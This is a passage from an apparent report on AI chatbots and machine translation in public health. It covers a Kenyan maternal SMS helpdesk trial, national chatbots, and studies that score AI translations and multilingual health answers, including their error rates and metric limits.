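The gain in postnatal visits is the most useful of these. Offering PROMPTS raised enrolment by 76 percentage points, so it took about ten extra enrolments to get one more woman to her recommended visits. The cost per additional woman was about $8 using the older cost estimate and $26 using the newer one, which is good value if the effect is real.

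The gains may be smaller than they look, because the women reported their own behaviour and knew whether they were getting the messages. Most of the gains also depend on statistical adjustment for differences between the groups, such as age and schooling. Without it, only the scores for knowledge and newborn care differed significantly. Adjustment is legitimate and makes estimates more precise, but results that depend on it deserve less confidence.

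The sixth score, for seeking care when a danger sign appears, showed no significant improvement, although this is where a helpdesk that spots emergencies ought to make the most difference. One part of it, care for the mother's own danger signs after birth, did rise by about two percentage points. Vatsa and colleagues could not separate the helpdesk's effect from that of the reminders and scheduled messages, but they noticed that almost all the gains were in things the scheduled messages mentioned. The AI may have contributed, but this pattern suggests that texts people wrote in advance produced much of the improvement.

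In a presentation that Williams cites, Jacaranda's staff claimed that care-seeking rose by roughly 27%, which is more than the trial supports. Vatsa and colleagues found an 18% relative increase in the number of women getting their recommended postnatal visits, but no significant change in how many sought medical advice for a concern. The trial was too small to detect effects on deaths. In an earlier trial, reported in *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior*, Jones, Kimenju and colleagues (2020) tested a forerunner of PROMPTS on new mothers in a single county.

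### Who enrols

Everyone in the main trial was already at a clinic and had access to a phone, and 95% could read English or Swahili easily. The trial therefore measured the effect of PROMPTS only on women the health system already reaches.

Ochieng’ and colleagues studied a poorer population, in the Nairobi informal settlements of Mathare and Kawangware. Of 738 women surveyed in 2022 who were pregnant or had a baby under one, 45% had enrolled in the service. Of those enrolled, 87% had sent at least one message, or 39% of all the women surveyed.

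Better-off women had 84% higher odds of enrolling than poorer women, and women with a college education had 70% higher odds than those with only primary schooling. The true gap is probably wider, because the survey was done by phone and missed women who could not be called.

In the same study, 96% of enrolled women attended antenatal care, compared with 89% of those not enrolled. The difference can't be credited to PROMPTS, because women mostly enrolled at antenatal clinics.

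### Malawi's chatbot and the African language gap

The Malawian health ministry's WhatsApp chatbot, described earlier, was scripted and had menus in English and Chichewa. It had 347,117 accesses. *Describing a National Chatbot Deployed by the Ministry of Health in Malawi* counts an access each time someone entered one of the chatbot's functions, so one person could produce several in a minute. About 11% of accesses involved the button for changing language, but the logs did not record which language people chose, so they don't show how many Malawians wanted the Chichewa version.

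The chatbot and the emergency call centre had problems that better answers would not have fixed. The chatbot was offline on 38% of days, and its longest gap, from February to December 2021, included the start of Malawi's vaccinations in March. The call centre closed for four months of that period because of unpaid bills. Users eventually accessed the vaccine features 3,179 times, under 1% of all accesses.

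Researchers reviewed 54 studies of language technology for public health in Africa and summarised their findings in allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa*. Most of the tools worked in only a few languages, chiefly English and French. Two studies showed a measurable improvement. The only system in operation with a measured effect was a Messenger chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines for Kenya and Nigeria, which was available only in English.

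PROMPTS looks like a second example, and it works in Swahili. The review may have stopped collecting studies before the trial was published, or it may have classed PROMPTS differently. Either way, almost no evidence exists on the outcomes of services in the languages where they are most needed.

### India's new chatbots

Several Indian governments launched WhatsApp chatbots in 2026, and the label "AI health chatbot" covers different kinds of services. Tamil Nadu's Nalam AI, launched in July, lets people register and get an outpatient ticket for government hospitals in 22 districts, according to *Tamil Nadu Launches Nalam AI, WhatsApp Healthcare Assistant* (Prakash KL, 2026). This appointment booking may save someone a morning in a queue, but the service's user numbers will not measure whether people get sound health advice.

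Mumbai's Vaidya AI, which began a three-month pilot in August, mostly helps people find nearby facilities and government health schemes. Srivastava (2026), in *BMC Launches AI-Powered WhatsApp Chatbot 'Vaidya AI' For Public Healthcare Services*, calls it multilingual but doesn't list the languages. A wrong answer can send someone to the wrong clinic, which matters, but less than wrong advice about bleeding in pregnancy.

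MATRI is an assistant that gives health information to pregnant women and new mothers. It is built into an existing WhatsApp service in English, Hindi and Assamese. *MATRI* (2026) describes a test on 781 real questions from that service, many of them short, vague and in a mixture of languages. IDR's *Can AI chatbots fix India's healthcare gap?* gives an example from another chatbot. A woman asked whether she could take calcium in the morning and iron in the afternoon, typing in Hindi in Latin letters mixed with English words. A chatbot that handles textbook Hindi may still have trouble with such a question.

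### Working out reach

Reach depends on a series of conditions, some of which AI can change. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 adults who speak a minority language, 80% have a phone they can use for a health agency's English-only chatbot, 30% of those find the service, 20% of those know enough English to use it, and 80% of those understand the reply. The chatbot therefore reaches 384 people, or 3.8% of the group.

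Each row below changes one or two of these invented numbers:

| Scenario | Have a phone | Find the service | Served in a language they know | Understand the reply | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 80% | 30% | 20% | 80% | 384 |
| AI adds their language | 80% | 30% | 90% | 80% | 1,728 |
| AI adds it, but writes it badly | 80% | 30% | 90% | 60% | 1,296 |
| English only, with outreach | 80% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 768 |
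| AI and outreach | 80% | 60% | 90% | 80% | 3,456 |

Adding the language helps greatly in this example, even when the writing is poor, though the table leaves out the harm that a misunderstood reply can do. But even if the AI served everyone who found it and they all understood it, it would reach only 2,400 people, because the other 7,600 have no phone or never hear of the service. To reach more people than that, the agency has to do something besides improving the AI.

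Phone access limits reach among the poorest. Ochieng' and colleagues cite figures showing that 89% of Kenyans have access to a mobile phone, but only 63% of the poorest fifth do. Using 63% in the second row cuts the number reached from 1,728 to 1,361.

Users usually find the service through other people. Clinic staff enrol women in PROMPTS, and Citizen Digital reports that community health promoters help spread it in villages. AI may extend its reach indirectly, because a service that answers most questions automatically can accept far more users than 18 nurses could handle alone, and any savings could pay for outreach.

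Each share in the calculation has to be a share of the people left after the previous step. National averages for all four would usually give the wrong answer, because the same people tend to be missing at several steps. For instance, someone without a phone is also more likely to have trouble reading. The numbers here are invented because agencies rarely publish the shares for a single language group.

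### Text messages, phone calls and smartphones

The choice of channel affects whom a service reaches. Text messages work on the cheapest phones without an internet connection, and PROMPTS is free for users, but texting requires reading and typing. Only 37% of the women in the PROMPTS trial sent texts often, and Vatsa and colleagues note that the service had no audio at the time for women who could not read or see well.

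WhatsApp allows longer replies, menus, pictures and voice notes, but it excludes anyone without a suitable phone and an internet connection. In early 2020, Malawi had 8.58 million mobile connections, 2.81 million internet users and 510,000 social media users, according to *Describing a National Chatbot Deployed by the Ministry of Health in Malawi*. Some people have two mobile connections, but a WhatsApp service there could still reach only a fraction of the people a text or call could. Smartphones have spread since then, so an agency choosing a channel today needs current figures for the group it wants to reach.

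Phone calls work on any phone and suit people who can't read. Malawians with symptoms overwhelmingly preferred the hotline to the chatbot, but human staff answered the hotline, and an AI voice may be less welcome. South Korea's CareCall uses an LLM to hold conversations over ordinary phone lines, which made it cheaper than earlier systems that needed sensors or smart speakers. Harrison and colleagues report that some workers told researchers people had stopped picking up because they disliked talking to an AI, and that staff then had to call back to make sure they were safe. The researchers interviewed only agency workers, so the recipients' views are known only second-hand.

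## Tests of AI translation of health texts

An AI translation extends the reach of a health message only if readers can rely on it. Researchers have tested AI translation mostly on hospital discharge instructions, which tell patients how to look after themselves at home. The results are good in Spanish and poor in Somali. They also depend on how the translations are scored, because human reviewers find errors that automatic scores can miss.

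### Scoring by people

Most hospital studies ask bilingual raters to score each translation from 1 to 5 on four scales. Fluency is how clearly the text reads, including its grammar and vocabulary. Adequacy is whether the information is accurate and complete. Meaning is whether the substance and connotations are preserved, and severity is how much an error could harm the patient, with 1 the worst. The scales are older than LLMs, and Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) used them in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* to rate translations of 20 common phrases in seven languages.

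Severity matters most to a health agency. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, a study at Seattle Children's Hospital, give examples of errors at each level:

| Severity score | English original | Translation, put back into English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (harms patient) | Check the position of the feeding tube | Check the position of the test tube |
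| 2 (impairs care) | Expect changes in sensation after surgery | Expect changes in poetry after surgery |
| 3 (delays care) | Call the cardiologist about limping | Call the cardiologist about [unintelligible] |
| 4 (unclear effect) | Call about lethargy | Call about excessive sleeping |

The Seattle team counted any score from 1 to 3 as a clinically impactful error.

Raters often disagree with each other. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers agreed only moderately in five of six languages. Raters may also guess which version came from a machine. They also know English, and in Seattle they saw the original beside each translation, so they could work out what a garbled sentence was supposed to mean more easily than a parent who needs the translation could.

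### Scoring by software

Human raters are slow and, for some languages, hard to find, so many studies use automatic metrics instead. The most common is BLEU, which measures how much the wording of a translation overlaps with a reference, usually a professional translation of the same text. It calculates the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the translation is shorter than the reference. Scores range from 0 to 100.

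In a made-up example, written in English for clarity, the reference translation is "Do not go to work if you have a fever and a rash". One translation leaves out "not", while the other gives the right advice in different words.

| | "Do go to work if you have a fever and a rash" | "Stay home from work if you have a rash and fever" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words in the reference | 12 of 12 | 8 of 11 |
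| Pairs | 10 of 11 | 5 of 10 |
| Triples | 9 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| Runs of four | 8 of 9 | 2 of 8 |
| Multiplier for shortness | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| BLEU | 85 | 35 |

The translation advising someone with measles to go to work scores 85 on BLEU, and the correct one scores 35. Google's guide to BLEU describes scores above 60 as often better than human. A related metric, chrF, compares runs of letters instead of words, which suits languages whose words change form a lot, but it also doesn't measure how harmful an error is. *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that such metrics penalise a wrong drug name no more than a harmless change of style. The study also found that the translation service had drafted the Arabic reference translation with AI, so the reference was not entirely human.

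Embedding metrics try to compare meanings instead of wordings. LaBSE, the one that matters most below, converts a sentence in any language it supports into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Its training pushes a sentence and its translation towards similar lists. To compare two sentences, the software treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

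Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Two arrows that point the same way score 1. "Stay home" and "do not go to work" share no words, but they can score well if their arrows point in similar directions.

A translation that drops a "not" can also score well. A simplified embedding might have just three numbers, for how much a sentence is about illness, how much it is about work, and whether it says to stay away. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, without such clear labels.) The correct sentence might be (9, 8, 1) and the reversed one (9, 8, −1). Their similarity is 144/146, or 0.986, because they differ only in the advice.

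In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) tested how often embedding models miss translation errors. They took 1,850 English sentences, each with a correct Greek translation and a copy containing one planted error, and checked whether five models, including LaBSE, scored the correct version higher. The best model did so for 89.3% of the sentences and failed on about 200. COMETKiwi, a metric designed to judge translations, reached 94.5%, but it was weaker than the embeddings on numbers, dates and times, which make up much of a quarantine notice. A public health agency's task is also harder than this test, because the agency has a score for only one translation and no correct version to compare it with.

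*BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) showed that translation metrics did not penalise errors in proportion to their seriousness when those errors reversed the sentiment of a text. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020), a study of negation in machine translation, found that the similarity of two languages only weakly predicts how hard it is to translate negation between them.

### What raters found in hospital instructions

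In 2024, a team led by the Boston paediatrician Ryan Brewster compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translators on 20 standard discharge instructions for children. According to Medical Xpress' *Machine translations similar to professionals for Spanish, Portuguese discharge instructions* (2024), both tools were rated similarly to the professionals in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, ChatGPT's translations scored 3 or lower for severity 33.3% of the time, compared with 23.3% for Google Translate's and 8.3% for the professionals'.

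Translations into Spanish have continued to score well. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 real instructions from a Boston emergency department. Two physicians and two interpreters gave the translations average scores between 4.8 and 5.0 on every scale. One rater objected to a single term, *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", but after review the team accepted it as one of several correct translations.

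The result is impressive, but the study had no professional translations for comparison. The researchers had also refined their prompt on earlier batches, so a nurse who types "translate this" may get worse translations. Finding no unacceptable translations in a sample of 100 also can't rule out rare ones. If 3% of Claude's translations were unacceptable, a sample this size would still contain none about 5% of the time.

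Martos and colleagues tested four languages on 34 instructions that Seattle Children's had actually issued. They split these into 148 sections, and professional translators scored the AI and human versions without knowing which was which. The table gives the share with at least one clinically impactful error:

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, AI | Whole instructions, professional |
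|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

AI should be held to the standard of real translators, who make mistakes. More than half of the professionally translated Chinese instructions contained an error that could affect care. But the AI translations into Somali fail any reasonable standard, since only one of the 34 was free of such errors.

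The Seattle hospital used Microsoft's dedicated translation software rather than an LLM, partly because its staff feared that an LLM would invent content. The hospital tried to improve the software by feeding it its own translated leaflets, but this helped only in Vietnamese. Microsoft had not enabled the option for Somali.

In a 2025 study, Brewster and colleagues used a simple prompt to have ChatGPT-4o translate 20 real discharge instructions into several languages. Its unedited translations were worst in Armenian and Somali. The Armenian ones averaged 2.4 for overall quality, against 3.6 for professional translations. Raters comparing three versions of the Somali translations preferred the unedited one 14% of the time. Results were much better when professionals corrected ChatGPT's drafts.

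The amount of text in a language on the web only roughly predicts how well AI translates into it. In the same study, ChatGPT-4o matched the professional translators in Bengali, which researchers have usually counted as under-represented, but fell somewhat short of them in Chinese, which is abundant online. Translations into Chinese were also poor in Seattle, perhaps because Chinese grammar differs so much from English grammar.

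Results also depend on the choice of texts, raters and model. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, found no potentially harmful errors in Vietnamese translations by ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot or Google Translate. They tested four short instructions with one translator per language, which may explain why their finding differs from the Seattle result. In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, experts rated Gemini's translations highest and ChatGPT's lower on every scale.

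In a small test, Jue (2026), an emergency physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, had phrases run through ChatGPT and Google Translate, then asked the hospital's translators to translate the output without seeing the English original. The translators could not use the original to guess what a bad sentence meant, so they were in much the same position as a patient. They found nonsensical phrases and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. Jue gives no counts and does not name the version of ChatGPT, so the test shows that such failures still occurred but not how often.

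### Insecticide for antibiotics

Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, sorted the errors that Google Translate made in Amharic and Tigrinya. They used 1,000 translated sentences, half from WHO's website and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. Native speakers labelled each one, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the labels. They found six kinds of error:

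| Kind of error | English | Translation, put back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Medical term | antivenom | anti-nutrients |
| Omission | strict non-weight bearing | strict weight bearing |
| Wrong sense of a word | masses (lumps) | collection |
| Word order or tense | you required a transfusion | you will require a transfusion |
| Figure of speech | wean down this medication | cut off breasts |
| Unit of measurement | 5 pounds | 5 kilograms |

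Medical terms caused most of the errors that carried a high or life-threatening risk. Omissions were especially dangerous when the missing word was a negation or the name of a drug. One Amharic translation omitted the drug's name from an instruction to take 500 mg twice a day for seven days.

Many of these errors were consistent. Google Translate regularly turned "antibiotics" into "insecticide" in Tigrinya, and it confused gonorrhoea with diabetes and smallpox with syphilis. An agency can fix consistent errors by checking a short list of terms with a speaker of the language before publishing, but to find random omissions, someone has to read the whole translation.

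Nigatu and colleagues also tried two ways to improve the translations without changing the software. They had an LLM simplify the English first, or they translated through Arabic, which is related to both target languages. Each method removed some errors and added others. When simplifying, the LLM correctly converted 5 pounds to 2.27 kg, but it also changed a patient's "stump" to the remaining part of a hand, although the original did not say which limb. Neither method could supply medical terms that the software lacked, so it still translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide".

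### Four LLMs, eight languages and no human raters

The most optimistic evidence about low-resource languages comes from *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 each translated 11 vaccine information statements from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and 11 American Cancer Society leaflets into eight languages. Content filters blocked two of Kimi's translations, leaving 702 of 704.

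The main method was automated back-translation. The same LLM translated each text back into English without access to the original, and LaBSE scored how close the two English versions were. The table also gives the BLEU overlap with a professional translation and each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages used to train LLMs.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | LaBSE after back-translation | BLEU against professional |
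|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6.48% | 0.945 | 33.4 |
| Chinese | 6.18% | 0.942 | 15.5 |
| Spanish | 4.41% | 0.954 | 54.3 |
| Vietnamese | 1.08% | 0.953 | 50.1 |
| Korean | 0.80% | 0.937 | 21.7 |
| Arabic | 0.67% | 0.976 | 41.6 |
| Tagalog | 0.008% | 0.950 | 43.8 |
| Haitian Creole | 0.003% | 0.955 | 37.2 |

Tagalog and Haitian Creole, the two low-resource languages, scored about the same on LaBSE as the four high-resource languages at the top of the table (p = 0.066). If these scores reflect real quality, they show a large improvement since 2024, when a third of ChatGPT's Haitian Creole scores indicated a potentially significant error.

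The team tested several possible objections to its results. A model might correct its own errors when translating back into English, so they had other models do the back-translation, and the average score fell by only 0.0009. They also compared the four models' translations and found them very similar. To check whether Tagalog scored well merely because it keeps English medical terms, they measured how many of these terms remained. The Tagalog translations kept 68% of them, but across the two low-resource languages, translations that kept more English did not score higher. Since the models might have memorised these public documents, the team also shuffled the sentences and repeated the test. The scores did not change significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and language.

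These checks are sensible, but they don't fix the known weakness of back-translation. A second LLM can hide errors in the Haitian Creole by correcting them as it translates, just as the first can. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the models learned from much of the same web text and can make the same mistakes.

The professional translations scored between 0.928 and 0.942 when the LLMs back-translated them, while Claude's own translations scored 0.987. This is probably because literal translations are easy to reverse, and so score higher than translations that rephrase a sentence to make it read naturally, although Claude may also be better than the professionals. Gemini had the lowest back-translation score of the four models, yet its translations were at least as close to the professional ones as the other models' were.

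Some scores may also reflect only the opening paragraphs of the documents. The standard version of LaBSE, which Kalogeros and colleagues used, processes at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ignores the rest. A vaccine information statement is longer than that, and the team does not explain in the methods section how it dealt with the limit.

The low-resource languages did worse on other measures in the study. COMET, a metric trained to predict human ratings, rated the high-resource translations as closer to the professional ones (0.879 against 0.837, p < 0.001). The models also agreed with each other least in Haitian Creole. Anyaegbuna and colleagues suggest that the LLMs convey the same information in different words, because professional conventions are less settled in these languages. That may be so, but worse translations would produce the same pattern, and only a human reader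 could tell which explanation is correct.

The cancer leaflets averaged 0.984 on LaBSE and the vaccine statements 0.919. This difference exceeds the 0.05 that Anyaegbuna and colleagues treat as meaningful, and it is far bigger than any difference between high- and low-resource languages. The researchers attribute it to the simpler, more declarative language of the cancer leaflets. For public health agencies, this gap is the most relevant one because vaccine statements are much closer to what a health department publishes.

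### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equally good"

The p-value of 0.066 means that if the two groups of languages really had the same scores, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 6.6% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5%, so this one is not significant. But a small study, or one with noisy scores, can miss a real difference. To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the data rule out anything that large.

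The Seattle team decided beforehand that a gap of 0.2 points between AI and professional translations would be large enough to matter. In the Spanish ratings for meaning, the professionals averaged 4.54 and the AI 4.46, a gap of 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20). The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the AI failed the test because the interval also reaches 0.20. For adequacy, the interval stopped at 0.19, and the AI passed.

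Anyaegbuna and colleagues set no such margin. They acknowledge that they have not demonstrated equivalence, although they titled a section of their discussion "Equivalent fidelity for low-resource languages". The low-resource languages scored slightly higher than the high-resource ones (0.952 against 0.948), so a larger sample would be unlikely to reveal a big deficit on LaBSE. But the team warns that LaBSE may miss the difference between "take" and "do not take", so even equal scores would not show that the translations were equally safe. They conclude that their data cannot justify relaxing human review.

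### WHO courses and pandemic sentences

Two other automatic tests used texts closer to public health work. In *OpenWHO*, Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) collected 26,824 sentences and their professional translations from WHO's former online training platform. The courses were behind a login, so they are less likely to be in LLMs' training data. The team tested several systems on one course, about hand hygiene, in nine low- to mid-resource languages.

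Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. These are some of its scores on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, beside those of NLLB-54B, a dedicated translation model:

| Language | NLLB-54B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Macedonian | 56.2 | 62.8 |
| Somali | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Sinhala | 48.6 | 54.6 |
| Tetun (Timor-Leste) | not supported | 51.9 |
| Armenian | 42.9 | 49.4 |

On this measure, all the systems scored 7 to 12 points lower in these low-resource languages than in French, Russian and Spanish, though scores in different languages are only roughly comparable. LaBSE scores did not show a clear gap between high- and low-resource languages.

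Gemini's lead came from having the whole document as context, which raised its score by more than three points. When it translated one sentence at a time, it was about as good as NLLB. An agency that uses an LLM should therefore paste in the entire notice rather than one line at a time.

Merx and colleagues also had another LLM count the errors. Gemini made fewer mistranslations than NLLB but left out more of the source and more often made the text more specific than the original. Gemini's advantage is smaller than it seems, because readers who would notice a garbled sentence won't notice a missing one. Somali had the worst error score of the eight languages compared. No human rated any of these translations, and the team says human evaluation is needed.

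Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested machine translation on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. They called a translation usable if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++. More than half of these languages had no commercial translation system in 2020, but at least one system now supports each of them.

Systems can translate poorly even into languages they support. Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde were consistently difficult, and some systems had BLEU scores below 5 in languages such as Dinka, a level described in Google's guide as "almost useless". Bansal and colleagues interpret such scores from LLMs as a sign that the models were making text up. When asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote in Sorani, a different variety.

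Bansal and colleagues found that Google Translate and Microsoft Translator usually beat the LLMs in low-resource languages, while Merx and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different systems, and Bansal and colleagues tested the cheaper versions of Gemini and Claude. They also used separate sentences, so the LLMs lacked the context that gave Gemini its advantage on the WHO course.

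Their repeated tests also show that quality can fall. Microsoft's scores for Somali and Tagalog dropped markedly between 2025 and 2026. An agency that tested and approved the service for Somali in 2025 would have been relying on an outdated result a year later.

### From hospital leaflets to public advisories

Public advisories are probably easier to translate than discharge instructions because agencies edit them for the general public. Doctors write discharge instructions in a hurry and include abbreviations and doses. In the only direct comparison here, by Nigatu and colleagues, Google Translate produced inadequate translations of 38.5% of the WHO sentences and 46.6% of the hospital sentences. Among the inadequate Amharic translations, one WHO sentence carried a life-threatening risk, compared with 7.75% of the hospital sentences.

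These percentages are not typical error rates, because the team deliberately included sentences that came back from the software looking very different. But they suggest that public texts are somewhat safer, though still far from safe. The Amharic WHO sentences had a BLEU score of 47.8, which is high quality by Google's guide.

Mistakes in advisories also do more damage than mistakes in discharge sheets. An advisory reaches everyone who reads that language, including some people with no other source, whereas a discharge sheet reaches one family, which may have heard the same advice from a nurse. Outbreaks bring new terms and rules that change from week to week, while most of these tests used stable, well-known material. Even the pandemic sentences in Bansal and colleagues' study came mainly from Wikipedia and scientific papers, with only 99 of about 2,100 taken from public announcements.

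None of the studies tested whether the intended readers understood the translations. Brewster and colleagues' 2025 study came closest by including 14 family caregivers, but 11 of them described their English as fully professional or native.

AI translation into many languages has not been tested, or has been evaluated only by software. Minnesota offers its measles poster in six languages besides English, but people rated AI translations in only two of them, Somali and Spanish, in these studies. Bansal and colleagues had to leave out Nuer and Congolese Swahili because the data files were missing or damaged. None of the studies covered an Indigenous language of the Americas. Anyaegbuna and colleagues did not separate standard written Arabic from the Moroccan, Egyptian or Levantine dialects that most Arabic-speaking patients in the United States speak.

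The models in these tests are also older than the ones agencies can now use. Among these studies, the most recent LLM with published human ratings in Somali is a version of ChatGPT-4o from November 2024. Newer models may well avoid many of its mistakes, and a few Somali readers could check this in an afternoon by comparing new translations with the original notice.

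## Tests of AI answers to health questions in different languages

Unlike a translation, a generative chatbot's answer has no approved original, so the facts can change with the language of the question. Suppose one mother asks in English when her son should have his second dose of measles vaccine, and another asks the same question in Spanish. The model may get one answer right and the other wrong. It may also give each mother an answer that is correct for a different country. For example, the Spanish answer may follow Mexico's vaccination schedule, which is not necessarily right for a child in Minneapolis.

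Researchers test AI models by asking them health questions with known answers in several languages. The results are reassuring for the strongest models in English, Spanish and Chinese, but the tests leave out many languages that underserved groups speak.

### Thirteen models on vaccines

For *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines: 1,340 in English, 250 in Spanish and 296 in Chinese. They tested seven models in October 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and six more in July 2025, including GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese.

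English seems to win, but the result depends on how the researchers put the question:

| Prompt | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 85.0% | 90.3% | 79.9% |
| With a few example questions and answers | 86.9% | 90.2% | 81.8% |
| With an instruction to reason step by step | 86.1% | 70.6% | 78.2% |

The models did better in Spanish than in English when given only the question, which is closest to how the public asks. The Spanish average is lower only because the step-by-step instruction reduced scores in that language by 20 points. The reason for such a large drop is unclear. In Chinese, Gemini 1.5 Pro got only 45.5% right, and leaving it out cuts the gap with English from 6 points to 3.

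Accuracy also varied by topic. The models got 93.0% of questions about misconceptions right, but only 82.5% of those about doses and recommendations. One wrong answer gave a two-dose schedule for people aged 15 or over, who need three doses. Another omitted that pregnancy rules out a live vaccine. A chatbot is therefore probably better at rebutting the myth that vaccines cause autism than at telling a parent when the next dose is due.

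### How unequal questions create a gap, or hide one

The questions in the three languages were not translations of each other. The Spanish and Chinese questions came from health authorities' material. The English set also included 422 questions from questionnaires in journal articles. These were harder, and the odds of a correct answer were about half as high.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 75% of hard ones right in English.

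| Model's real ability in Somali | Easy questions in English set | Easy questions in Somali set | English score | Somali score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in English | 80% | 30% | 91% | 81% |
| 10 points worse | 30% | 80% | 81% | 81% |

In the first row, the scores show a gap that doesn't exist. In the second, they hide a real one.

The vaccine test resembles the second row, because the harder questions were in English. When Chen and colleagues left out the questionnaire items, the odds of a correct answer were significantly lower than in English, by 37% in Spanish and 38% in Chinese. If models get a question right 90% of the time in English, that means they get it right about 85% of the time in the other two languages. Their results for the full set are inconsistent, with a highly significant language gap in one analysis and no significant gap in another.

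A fair comparison between languages requires asking the same questions in each. Chen and colleagues translated 100 questions into all three languages and put them to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The gaps between languages were small and not significant. When English and Chinese were compared, each model got at most seven questions right in one language but wrong in the other, and these were mostly about safety or doses. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent language gap came from differences between the question sets.

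That is plausible, but the matched test is weak evidence for it. With seven such disagreements, the statistical test would detect a gap only if the same language did worse in all seven. The two models tested also had small gaps on the unmatched questions, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 89.1% in English, 91.7% in Spanish and 89.9% in Chinese. Grok-3, whose score fell from 90.1% in English to 71.7% in Chinese, was not in the matched test. The gap may have narrowed partly because the matched test left out the models with larger gaps.

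### Matched questions in English and Chinese

A larger matched comparison, *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), had results in the same direction. In May 2025, the researchers typed 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections, into the public websites of 11 chatbots, including GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. One bilingual expert translated the questions into Chinese, and another translated them back as a check.

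The chatbots gave 1,650 answers in each language, of which 95.27% were right in English (78 wrong) and 93.82% in Chinese (102 wrong), a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers also rated how complete, precise and understandable the answers were, and found no overall difference between the languages. However, yes-or-no questions are easier to score well on, since guessing gets half of them right.

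Instructing the chatbots to answer as a committee of leading experts lowered accuracy to about 91.5% in English and 91.8% in Chinese. This may be partly because the instruction also allowed "don't know" as an answer, which counted as wrong.

In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked six newer models 36 open questions, in English and Chinese, about osteonecrosis of the femoral head, in which bone in the hip dies. The models were ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro. Two specialists scored the 432 answers against clinical guidelines. The median accuracy score was 5 out of 5 for every model in both languages.

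The specialists also counted minor omissions related to safety:

| Model | English (of 36 answers) | Chinese (of 36 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 |

That makes 8 in English and 16 in Chinese. The numbers are small, and the specialists found no serious safety problem in either language, but an average accuracy score can hide this kind of difference. ChatGPT and Claude also gave less actionable advice in Chinese than in English, while Gemini gave more actionable advice in Chinese.

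No model's answers were simple enough for patients in either language. The most readable English answers, from ChatGPT, required about a 12th-grade reading level, while the target was sixth grade. An agency would presumably tell the models to write simply, but Cao and colleagues did not.

*Ensuring Accuracy and Equity in Vaccination Information From ChatGPT and CDC* (Joshi, Ha and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's answers to 16 common questions about childhood vaccines with the CDC's own. The CDC's English answers were also at a 12th-grade reading level, which misses the target. Even in this early test, both sources were almost always accurate in English and Spanish, although some of ChatGPT's Spanish read like English translated word for word.

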